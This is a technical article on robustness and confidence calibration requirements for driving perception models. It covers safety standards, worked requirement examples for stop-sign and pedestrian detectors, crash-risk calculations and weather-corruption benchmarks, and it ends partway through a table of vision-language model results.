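# Robustness and Prediction Certainty in Machine-Learning Perception for Automated Driving

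## What robustness and prediction certainty mean for a driving perception model

An automated vehicle relies on a perception model, which is trained to turn data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, usually a set of labelled boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and signs. The rest of the driving system acts on that description. If a pedestrian is missing from it, the car may fail to brake even though its planning software and brakes work correctly.

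Two measurable properties of the model affect this danger. Robustness is the degree to which the model keeps meeting its requirements when something disturbs its input, such as fog, a noisy sensor or a person trying to deceive it. Prediction certainty is how closely the model's confidence in an output matches the output's actual chance of being right. Machine-learning (ML) researchers study both as ordinary measures of model quality. Safety engineers write requirements for both, test them before release and use confidence scores while the vehicle drives. How much improving either one lowers the risk of a crash is harder to determine, and depends on the processing steps between the camera and the brakes.

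### From a camera image to the brakes

A car approaching a crossing at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 30 images a second travels a little under half a metre between images. Each image goes into a pedestrian detector, typically a deep neural network. The network consists of many layers of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, come from training on images in which people have marked the pedestrians. Gauerhof's *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* describes a detector small enough to run on modest hardware in a car. It was trained and tested on a public collection of 346 video clips, about 82,000 images in all, from drives in North America, Germany and Ukraine in all seasons, by day and by night.

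For each image, the detector outputs a list of possible objects, each with a box (position, width and height), a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most entries are useless, so engineers set a threshold, such as 0.5, and discard everything below it. Post-processing software then merges duplicate boxes, links boxes in successive images into tracks and, in some systems, compares the tracks with radar data. The planner receives the remaining objects, estimates where each is heading, and chooses a path and speed for the car. If a pedestrian's path crosses the car's, the planner sends a braking command.

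A perception model produces a false negative when it misses a real pedestrian and a false positive when it draws a box where there is no pedestrian. Gauerhof explains that a car may run over a pedestrian it overlooks, while sudden braking for a "ghost object" can cause a rear-end collision. The model can also draw a box in the right place but give it the wrong label. Gauerhof attributes a fatal Tesla crash to a perception function that misclassified a crossing truck with a white tarpaulin while the driver was not steering.

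These errors differ in how easily the rest of the system can correct them. A false positive in a single image is easy to filter out, and tracking can fill in a detection missed in a single image. But a pedestrian who goes undetected for a full second leaves the car about 14 metres less to brake in. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, therefore suggests that developers may do better to reduce false negatives and tolerate some scattered false positives than to treat the two alike.

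Counting errors requires a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 50 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the prediction sits 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Many tests accept a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. However, IoU does not reflect how dangerous an error is. A box that contains the whole pedestrian but is twice as wide scores 0.5, and so does a box that covers only half of the pedestrian, though the second leaves part of a person in space that the planner may treat as free.

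Researchers usually summarize a detector's performance with one number, mean average precision (mAP). For each object class, they sort the detector's boxes from highest to lowest confidence score. After each box, they calculate the precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. For example, in a test with three pedestrians, a detector might produce four boxes scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with only the second box wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is then 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the simplest version of average precision is their mean, 0.81.

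If the scores were 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 instead, the order would stay the same, so average precision would still be 0.81, even though the false box would now have a score of 0.98. Average precision depends on how the scores rank the boxes, not on their values, so it cannot show whether a confidence of 0.98 is justified. An mAP measured on clear images also cannot show how the model performs in fog. A benchmark only compares methods with one another. Gauerhof points out that the best of them may still not be good enough, while a model with lower average performance may be safe if it meets its safety requirements.

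### The two properties defined

Burton lists robustness and prediction certainty among the kinds of requirement that engineers can place on a perception model. Other kinds include what the task is (which objects, at what sizes and distances) and how accurately the model must perform it.

Burton defines robustness as robustness against small changes in the input. These may come from the surroundings, such as a change of light, or from the technical system, such as sensor noise. He also includes adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model fail. A change is small in this sense if the right answer stays the same, however many pixels it affects. A sticker on a road sign changes very few pixels of an image, while heavy fog changes nearly all of them, but Burton counts poor weather among the natural disturbances too, and the model should still recognize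 a pedestrian in fog.

For prediction certainty, Burton asks that the confidence value correspond to the actual probability that the output is right or wrong. About 80% of the detections that a model scores at 0.8, for example, should be correct. Engineers call this agreement calibration. A classifier's scores often come from the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax gives the scores the form of probabilities but does not ensure that they match how often the model is right.

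Calibration is a property of a set of detections. A single detection is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a confidence score of 80% is accurate. Checking calibration requires many detections with similar scores, and the result holds for images like those tested.

Neither property implies the other. Imagine two detectors, each of which gives every box the same score in a given kind of weather:

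| | Score in clear weather | Boxes that are right | Score in fog | Boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 80% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 90% | 0.50 | 50% |

Detector A is robust, since fog lowers its performance by only one percentage point, but it is overconfident because it gives every box a score of 0.95 although one in five is wrong. Detector B is fragile but perfectly calibrated. Its performance collapses in fog and its scores fall by the same amount, so the vehicle could slow down or hand over control. But calibration does not make B's boxes more accurate, and a car with this detector might be unable to drive in fog.

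In practice, the two properties are less separate than they appear in the table. Detector B's calibration in fog is an assumption of the example. If a real detector's scores stayed at 0.90 while its performance fell to 50%, it would be both less robust and poorly calibrated in fog.

Robustness and prediction certainty are related to other properties discussed in the safety literature: accuracy (how often the model is right), generalisation (whether it stays right on images that were not in its training data), bias (whether it fails more often for some groups of people or objects) and explainability (whether a person can find out why it gave an output).

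### Why they count as ML-specific

Conventional safety-critical software has its own properties to check. Burton mentions division by zero and pointer mismatches, in which a program reads or writes the wrong place in memory. Such an error is a fault whatever the program is for. An engineer can find and correct the line that contains it, and tools can search for more of the same kind.

These checks remain useful for the software that trains and runs a neural network, but they do little about the network's own mistakes. A detector's code is mostly multiplications and additions, and a good detector and a bad one run the same code with different weights. A detector may overlook a person in a wheelchair because its training images contained hardly any wheelchair users, and a code review would not reveal the problem. Gauerhof describes the underlying difficulty as missing traceability, meaning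 that no line of code corresponds to a given requirement.

ML perception also lacks a complete specification. Developers turn to ML when they cannot write rules for what a pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light, and they use training images in place of those rules. Some requirements therefore appear only after developers have chosen the technology. An engineer can use the safety goal of not hitting pedestrians to derive the distance at which the car must detect them. Gauerhof argues that robustness against different sorts of noise does not follow from the goal in the same way, because it depends on the particular ML function.

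### What the three standards cover

The two main safety standards for road vehicles are also divided this way, with one covering broken systems and the other inadequate ones. The ISO 26262 series covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction can come from a failed memory chip or a programming mistake. The series is based on the assumption that the function would be safe if it worked as intended.

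ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing in the system has broken. These hazards come from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in technical performance. The standard applies to driving automation from level 1 (driver assistance) to level 5 (full automation). It excludes cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262. Its example causes include an inability to perceive the environment correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input. ISO calls such factors particularly relevant to ML, but they are not unique to it, since a hand-written image-processing program can also fail in glare. "ML-specific" is best read as a matter of degree, because these weaknesses are harder to foresee in a trained model and there is no line of code to correct.

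The third document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It adapts and extends the other two for the AI elements of a vehicle, drawing on ISO 26262 for malfunctions and on ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. Unlike ISO 21448, it also applies to AI unrelated to perceiving the surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. The older standards still cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set detailed pass marks for a pedestrian detector, because ISO judged that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements. It concentrates instead on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

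PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a lighter kind of document than a full International Standard, and it is due for replacement. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and abandoned two projects that would have turned it into a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two new projects for full International Standards under the title *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements. Later parts could cover specific methods such as ML. Both projects are at the start of the process, and the 2024 edition remains the published one. ISO also marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025, and a new edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary was at the working-draft stage in March 2026. Developers therefore have to base safety arguments on definitions that may change during the life of a vehicle programme.

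### From a cause to a hazard

ISO 21448 describes how an insufficiency leads to harm as a chain of cause and effect, and Burton gives a similar chain for ML. In the example of the pedestrian at the crossing, the cause might be that the training images contain few people in fog. The detector has therefore learned to depend on sharp outlines, which is the insufficiency. This may have no effect during years of clear weather. When fog arrives, it acts as the triggering condition, and the detector outputs no box. This is the error, which ISO 21448 calls an output insufficiency. If post-processing does not compensate for it, the planner treats the road as free and the car keeps its speed, which is hazardous behaviour and creates the hazard. Harm follows only if somebody is on the road and nobody regains control in time.

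The number of errors a perception model makes is a poor measure of danger on its own, because some errors do not change what the car does. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop sign whose design was absent from the training data. If the model does not recognise the sign, the car may drive through. If the model mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

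The same error can also have different causes. Fog, an unfamiliar posture and an adversarial sticker may all lead to a missing bounding box, and Abrecht and colleagues argue for working on the causes because each calls for a different remedy. It is also unclear which standard covers the sticker. Abrecht and colleagues treat an adversarial patch that hides a stop sign as a triggering condition in the sense of ISO 21448, whereas ISO leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard. An attacker can use a sticker without breaking into any of the vehicle's computers, so it is not obvious which team in a company should be responsible for this threat.

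A more robust detector produces fewer errors when the triggering condition occurs. Trustworthy confidence scores help after detection, because a low score on a doubtful box gives the rest of the system a reason to slow down or consult another sensor. In an excerpt from a safety analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton lists lack of robustness as a source of false negatives and unreliable confidence values as a source of incorrect classification. Even a well-calibrated detector gives no warning when it misses a pedestrian altogether, because there is no box to score and the planner receives no sign of the pedestrian. Only a more robust detector, or an independent source such as radar, can report that pedestrian to the planner.

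## Writing requirements that can be measured

A safety goal such as stopping at every stop sign describes what the whole car does, while a perception model only outputs bounding boxes. Before anyone can test the model against the goal, engineers have to work out which boxes the car needs, how early it needs them and how often the model may miss them.

### The safety contract

Burton writes such a requirement as a contract:

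∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

I is the set of all possible inputs, and i is one of them, such as a camera image. A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions, for example that the lens is clean and the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds and weather for which its developers designed it. M is the trained model together with its post-processing, and M(i) is its output for i. G is true if the output meets the guarantees, for example that a correctly placed box surrounds every pedestrian within 50 metres. The line means that for every input that meets the assumptions, the output meets the guarantees. When an assumption fails, the contract guarantees nothing about the output, and another part of the car has to detect the failure.

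No trained detector meets its guarantees on every image, and nobody could check every image anyway. Burton therefore also gives a probabilistic form:

[Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A and G] ÷ [Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A] ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of encountering input i while driving in the ODD, so the left side is the probability that the model meets its guarantees when the assumptions hold. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest probability that counts as acceptably safe.

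Nobody knows P(i) for real roads, so engineers count failures in a test instead. Among the test inputs that meet the assumptions, the measured failure rate λ is the fraction for which the model breaks a guarantee. The model passes if 1 − λ is greater than AC. This count gives every test image the same weight, which can mislead if some conditions are more common on the road than in the test. Suppose a detector fails on 3% of clear images and 50% of foggy ones. If 1% of the test images show fog, λ is about 3.5%, and the detector passes with an AC of 0.95. In a region with fog 10% of the time, it would fail on 7.7% of images and miss the same criterion.

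A single pass rate is rarely enough. ISO 21448 uses validation targets, which are measurable values that help developers argue that the acceptance criterion is met. Burton writes the condition for meeting a target as E(S, M) ≥ VT, where S is a set of test inputs, M is the model, and VT is the target value. E is a measure calculated from the model's results on S, such as the share of pedestrians it finds in fog.

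### A stop sign within 80 metres

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example for a stop-sign detector. In it, Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, without giving a figure. Dividing by the number of signs a car passes in that distance gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The system architect then decides how many frames with a detection the car needs before it acts, and calculates from its top speed and worst-case braking how far away the sign may be at that point. Hawkins arrives at these requirements:

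| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed signs | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres |
| False signs | Where there is no stop sign, do not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| Position | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Performance | Reach an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
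| Robustness | Reach the same mAP across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage |

The first three come from the vehicle's safety analysis. The last two translate them into terms an ML team can use in training and testing.

The robustness requirement has four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for three other features, which makes 1,728 combinations. Hawkins asks for data on every viable one. The example's dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. That averages about 30 images per combination, or less than one per class in each combination, before the team sets any aside for testing. Some combinations, such as thick fog with strong glare, may never occur, and Hawkins fills gaps with synthetic images. Without a definition of "high" fog, such as a visibility in metres, two test teams could reach opposite verdicts on the same detector.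 Hawkins shows a robustness result for one disturbance, an artificial haze.

### Misses that come in clusters

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, so a camera that takes 10 frames a second records the sign about 58 times. The 95% requirement allows about three misses in those 58 frames. If misses were independent and each frame had a 5% chance of one, the chance of missing the sign in all 58 would be 0.05⁵⁸, which is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵.

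A detector could find 95 of 100 stop signs in every frame where they appear and never find the other five, perhaps because ivy covers half of each. It would detect a stop sign in 5,510 of 5,800 frames, exactly 95%, and meet the requirement. A car that uses this detector and passes one stop sign per mile would miss about 50 in 1,000 miles.

The timing of the misses also matters. Comfortable braking at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h takes 48 metres, so the car has to recognise the sign in the first 32 metres, or about 23 frames. A detector could miss one sign in eight throughout those 23 frames, find it in every later frame, and still reach 95% overall.

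Real detectors' misses tend to come in consecutive frames. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, explain that successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever hides an object in one frame usually hides it in the next. In one example from a public driving dataset, a laser-based detector followed a car for some time and then lost it for three frames, probably because the car was distant and black. If a tracker treated misses as independent, with a 5% miss rate, its estimate of the chance that the car was still there would fall from 99.9% to 11%. If it modeled misses as persistent, the estimate would fall only to 87.5%. When Motro and Ghosh built persistence into their tracker, it performed better with all three detectors they tried.

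One remedy is to write the requirement for short sequences of frames. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an experimental pedestrian braking system that runs in a simulator. One requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, at 10 frames a second, the system shall miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame (20%). A detector that misses every fifth frame meets this requirement despite its 20% miss rate, while one that misses 2% of pedestrians throughout the sequence does not. This is appropriate for a car with a tracker, since tracking can fill in a single missing frame.

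Another method derives the detector's requirement from the accepted risk. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies it to an aircraft system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs on the ground. The safety assessment allows a missed sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The software looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If misses are independent, the binomial formula puts the chance of seven or more misses below this limit as long as the detector misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

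But a detector that misses the same one sign in ten in all 12 images also has a miss rate of 10%, and it fails to confirm signs 500 times as often as the safety objective allows. Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated. According to Pai, assuming independence is therefore acceptable for setting the requirement but not for checking it, and the tests must use realistic image sequences. The 10% limit is useful only alongside a direct test of how often the system fails to confirm a sign. Supporting the objective with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 separate encounters without a failure.

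For the stop-sign example, such a requirement could be that, in each listed condition, the car shall confirm at least 99.9% of stop signs before it comes within 50 metres of them. The car confirms a sign by detecting it in at least 6 of 12 successive frames. The 99.9% figure would suit a car that passes one stop sign per mile and may miss one every 1,000 miles.

### What mAP and the false-detection rule leave open

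Hawkins treats mAP as a composite of the three vehicle-level requirements and notes that developers must still justify the 0.90 threshold against them. This is hard to do. Suppose a test has 1,000 frames with one stop sign each, and the detector finds 900 of the signs with no false boxes. Its average precision is 0.90, which passes, but it has detected the sign in only 90% of frames.

A detector can have perfect average precision even if the planner doesn't receive every object it detects. For example, a detector might draw a correct box around a sign in each of 1,000 frames and score every false box lower than any correct one, which gives an average precision of 1.0. If 200 of the correct boxes score below 0.5 and the car discards boxes below that threshold, the planner receives the sign in only 80% of frames.

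The position requirement has a similar gap, because mAP measures position by the overlap of boxes in the image (IoU). A sign 0.8 metres wide at a distance of 40 metres might be 20 pixels across in a typical camera image. If the detector draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the IoU is still 0.91. But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign at 38.1 metres, an error of 1.9 metres.

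A video detector can also take much longer to pick up a new object without losing average precision. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) found this in most of the detectors they tested in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*.

A requirement for bad weather needs to name both the score threshold and the condition. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set an existing detector's threshold to miss no more than 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On a second dataset, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and meeting the 20% limit there produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No planner could use such output, so a limit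 on misses is of little use without a limit on false alarms in the same conditions.

The stop-sign example limits false alarms, but its wording allows two readings. The phrase "with a probability > 99% per frame" may mean that the detector must report no stop sign in at least 99% of frames without one. At 10 frames a second, that permits 360 false detections an hour, which may be harmless if scattered but dangerous if consecutive. The phrase may instead mean that the detector must never report a false sign with a confidence score above 0.99. A detector that reported a false sign in every frame with a score of 0.98 would then comply, and a car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would brake for it.

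*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* avoids the ambiguity by limiting false positives to 0.1% per image. It counts them per image because an ordinary false positive rate depends on the number of places where the detector correctly drew no box, and an image has no definite number of them. For stop signs, a limit on how many false signs the system confirms per hour of driving would be clearer still, because the car brakes when a sign is confirmed.

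### A requirement for confidence scores

Nothing in the stop-sign example requires the confidence scores to be accurate, although the second reading of the false-detection rule would depend on it. A requirement for prediction certainty could read as follows:

> The test team shall group the detector's boxes by confidence score, in steps of 0.1 from 0.5 upwards, separately for each object class, each distance band (0–25, 25–50 and 50–80 metres) and each weather and light condition in the ODD. In every group, the average score shall differ from the share of correct boxes by no more than 0.05 for stop signs and pedestrians, and 0.10 for other classes. A box is correct if its label is right and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

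These numbers are only a starting point, and developers would have to derive the final ones from how the planner uses the scores. The range in the draft starts at 0.5 on the assumption that the car discards boxes with lower scores. If the planner also uses those boxes, for instance to slow down as a precaution, the range has to include them. The tolerance applies in both directions because scores that are too high can make the car brake for signs that do not exist, and scores that are too low can make it discard real ones.

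Object classes need to be measured separately because common objects dominate a pooled result. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Detection worsened most for buses and comparatively little for cars. The foggy test images contained 2,134 cars and 23 buses, so a detector could be wrong about every bus with almost no effect on the pooled result. The tolerance is tighter for stop signs and pedestrians because of the harm that errors about them can cause.

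Distance bands address a similar problem. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a car that fills about 200 by 150 pixels at 10 metres but only 25 by 18 at 80 metres. Common methods of correcting scores do not account for this. If boxes with a score of 0.8 are right 90% of the time nearby and 70% of the time far away, and there are equally many of each, the scores look perfectly calibrated overall. But the scores of the distant boxes are too high, and braking decisions at 50 km/h depend on those boxes.

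The requirement must treat weather and light conditions separately because scores that are accurate on clear days may not be accurate in fog or at night. Mahin and colleagues also measured the average gap between confidence and correctness, and found it smallest for the three detectors from the widely used YOLO family. One design may therefore meet a tolerance that another cannot. Detection performance fell by up to 62.9% at night, so the certainty requirement cannot replace limits on missed objects.

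Each of these divisions increases the amount of test data needed. To measure a share of about 80% to within five percentage points, a team needs about 250 independent boxes. Three classes, three distance bands, five weather and light conditions and five score groups make 225 combinations, which together require more than 55,000 boxes. Successive frames of the same sign do not count as independent. With only 23 buses, the uncertainty would be about 16 points either way. A team that cannot collect enough boxes for a group can merge it with a similar one and justify the merger, or exclude the condition from the ODD. It may also set a separate limit on the remaining error rate, the share of all inputs on which the model is confident and wrong.

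### From missed frames to crashes

None of these requirements yet gives the risk of a crash. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety cases make claims about crashes per million miles at the top and about the share of correctly labelled images at the bottom, with no calculation in between. Their method begins with an upper limit on the probability that a perception error causes a crash, and divides it among hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation with a sequence of errors that is long enough to cause a crash in it. For each one,

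P(crash) ≤ P(situation) × P(error sequence in that situation) × P(crash after that sequence)

Engineers then estimate the middle term separately for conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded scenes, and weight each estimate by how often the condition occurs. Finally, they calculate the probability of the error sequence from the single-frame error rate, which they can measure on a test set.

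Salay and colleagues apply this to a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, using a laser-based detector that runs at 10 frames a second. The tracker loses the vehicle after the detector misses it in nine frames in a row. If braking is then interrupted for about half a second, or five more frames, a crash can become unavoidable. A dangerous sequence is therefore at least 14 misses in a row during an approach of up to 55 frames.

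In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, which raises the rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. At these rates, if misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000 for an ordinary approach and 1 in 490 for a crowded one. They assume one such approach every 500 metres and a crash after every dangerous sequence, which gives a limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

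That figure applies to each frame, so at 10 frames a second and 40 km/h it allows up to one crash about every 5,000 kilometres. The true rate may be far lower, since several of the assumptions are pessimistic. Nearly nine tenths of the limit comes from crowded scenes. The detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in them, but the 67 crowded frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. Collecting more of them could therefore lower the limit a great deal without any change to the detector, and the team would not have learned this from an overall mAP.

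The assumption of independence is optimistic, however. Salay and colleagues concede that it does not hold for unusual cars, which the detector is likely to miss in every frame once it has missed them in one. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were unusual in this way, these vehicles would add ten times the calculated probability of a dangerous sequence. They propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars, but somebody would still have to decide which cars are unusual and estimate how common they are.

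Engineers must also use judgement to choose which situations and conditions to analyse and how much to allow for crashes that fit no pattern on their list. Salay and colleagues do not set a value for this allowance in the case study, but they suggest basing it on an American list of pre-crash scenarios. That list covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, which would make the allowance 0.6%. It describes crashes by human drivers, which may be a poor guide to crashes by automated cars because a detector may fail in situations that people find easy.

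The acceptable probability of a crash comes from the safety case for the whole vehicle, and the method only divides it up. A company that accepted one collision with a stopped vehicle per 10 million kilometres would need a limit about 2,000 times lower than the one in the case study.

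## Testing robustness to weather, light and sensor faults

Crash-risk estimates depend on the model's miss rates, and a miss rate measured on clear days does not hold in fog. Developers therefore deliberately disturb the model's input and measure how much its performance drops.

### Setting up the test

The team first lists the disturbances that the model may encounter. Many are conditions that the ODD may allow, such as rain, fog or low sun. Others are sensor faults, such as dead pixels or a dirty lens on a camera, or lost beams on a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *S2R-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that pairs real bad weather with simulated versions, describes another fault, in which bumps in the road shift the camera and lidar out of alignment.

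Each disturbance needs several levels of severity, preferably in physical units. For fog, the usual measure is visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, visibility is about 165 metres in light fog, 100 metres in moderate fog and 50 metres in dense fog. But *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) calls fog dense at 100 metres.

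How much a disturbance changes an image is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. Fog alters almost the whole image but leaves local structure intact. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels, but Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) found in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* that it did drastic harm. Conditions labelled "hard" may also be no harder for a model than those labelled "easy". In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), one driving model's planned path was off by an average of 0.79 metres in "easy" rain and 0.75 metres in "hard" rain, compared with 0.69 metres on clean images.

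The team then runs the model on the same images at every level, so that only the disturbance changes, and records each result separately. The levels should be close together and extend somewhat beyond the limits of the ODD, because performance can collapse suddenly. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) describes one scene in which a model's driving score fell from 94 to 86 as the blur radius rose to 5. At a radius of 6, the planned path left the drivable area. A test that stopped at 5 would have found only a mild decline. The scene was chosen to show such a failure, so it does not indicate how common these failures are.

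Some systems also check images before the model receives them. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins allows for a filter that rejects images that are too dark or noisy and can put the car into a safe state. Test results for such a system should include the share of images the filter rejects in each condition. Otherwise, a detector could look robust in heavy rain because it received only the easier images.

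### What an average can hide

Michaelis and colleagues summarise such results with two numbers, mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC):

mPC = (1/N_c) Σ_c (1/N_s) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC ÷ P(clean)

P(c, s) is the model's performance, usually its average precision, under disturbance c at severity s. N_c is the number of disturbances and N_s the number of severity levels. The first formula gives the mean of all the results, and the second divides this mean by the performance on clean images.

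Suppose a detector has an average precision of 0.90 on clean images and these results under disturbance:

| Disturbance | Light | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Glare | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Sensor noise | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Dirty lens | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Fog | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The mPC is 0.80 and the rPC is 89%, even though the detector barely works in dense fog. If its performance there fell to zero, the mPC would drop by only 0.01. A second detector that scored 0.78 in every cell would rank below the first, though it would be far safer in fog.

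The mean also depends on the choice of disturbances. If the team added five kinds of mild noise and the detector scored 0.88 on each, the mPC would rise to 0.84 without any change to the detector. The rPC has a further weakness, because it favors models that already score poorly on clean images. A detector that scores 0.40 on clean images and 0.38 on disturbed ones has an rPC of 95%.

A safety requirement should therefore apply to each cell. A minimum of 0.80 would rule out the first detector because it scores lower in moderate and dense fog. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) also reports the worst result across all disturbances at a given severity, which is a better single number for this purpose than the mean.

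### The haze test on the stop-sign detector

Hawkins tests the chosen stop-sign detector with artificial haze, which stands in for fog. The method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, and mixes every pixel with a fixed haze colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

The haze level ε ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which makes it a single solid colour. The detector met the required mAP of 0.9 up to ε = 0.5, where half of every pixel's value comes from the haze.

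Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, which this formula ignores. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use a standard optical law to add fog to clear images. Under that law, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from a distance d is e^(−βd), where β is the density of the fog, and the visibility is about 3/β. The haze level for an object at distance d is therefore 1 − e^(−βd). It reaches 0.5 when the visibility is about 4.3 times the distance to the object:

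| Distance to the sign | Visibility at which real fog matches ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 80 m | 346 m |
| 50 m | 216 m |
| 20 m | 86 m |

The detector has to find signs from 80 metres away, and at that distance the result covers only thin fog, with a visibility of about 350 metres or more. When visibility is 100 metres, a sign 80 metres away has a haze level of 0.91. The level falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign, which is less than half the distance it needs to brake comfortably from 50 km/h.

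Detectors can lose a lot of performance in fog that thickens with distance. Michaelis and colleagues added artificial fog of this kind to test a standard detector trained on clear images. It kept 83% of its average precision at a visibility of about 600 metres, 69% at 300 metres and 51% at 150 metres. The stop-sign detector might do better, since signs are easier to recognise than many other objects, or it might do worse. Testing it with haze applied evenly across the image cannot show which.

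Paterson and colleagues developed DeepCert for classifiers, which receive a sign already cropped from the picture, in their case at 32 by 32 pixels. A detector also has to find the sign. In their experiments, the two best models seemed robust to haze for one speed-limit sign, losing hardly any accuracy, because they defaulted to that label and gave it even to an image of nothing but haze.

Hawkins wants to show that the detector is at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a competent human driver. A curve of mAP against haze cannot show this unless people are tested on the same images. The curve is more useful for choosing between models. In Paterson and colleagues' experiments, the model with the best accuracy on clear images (98.8%) became less accurate than one that scored 98.4% on them once the haze level ε exceeded about 0.7. Hawkins also suggests that the test results could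 lead to a limit on the fog in which the car may drive. This limit would have to be a visibility in metres, because a car on the road cannot measure ε.

### From image benchmarks to driving models

ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, became the model for this kind of test. It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to images, each at five severities. Michaelis and colleagues adapted it to object detectors later that year. On a set of street scenes, a standard detector's average precision fell from 36.4% on clean images to 12.2% on corrupted ones, a relative performance under corruption (rPC) of 33%.

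Researchers then extended the approach to other sensors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, applied 25 disturbances at six severities to lidar data. Dong and colleagues followed in 2023 with 27 disturbances for 3D detectors, which place boxes in space rather than in the image. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) covers systems that combine camera and lidar. Scores from these benchmarks are hard to compare. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats other papers' results only as context, because the recipes, severity levels and evaluation software differ.

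More recent tests include vision-language models, which take in images and text and can answer questions about a scene or plan a path. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five of them under four artificial disturbances. On 1,117 questions about the objects around a car, the models answered this percentage correctly:

| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Partly blocked lens |
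|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
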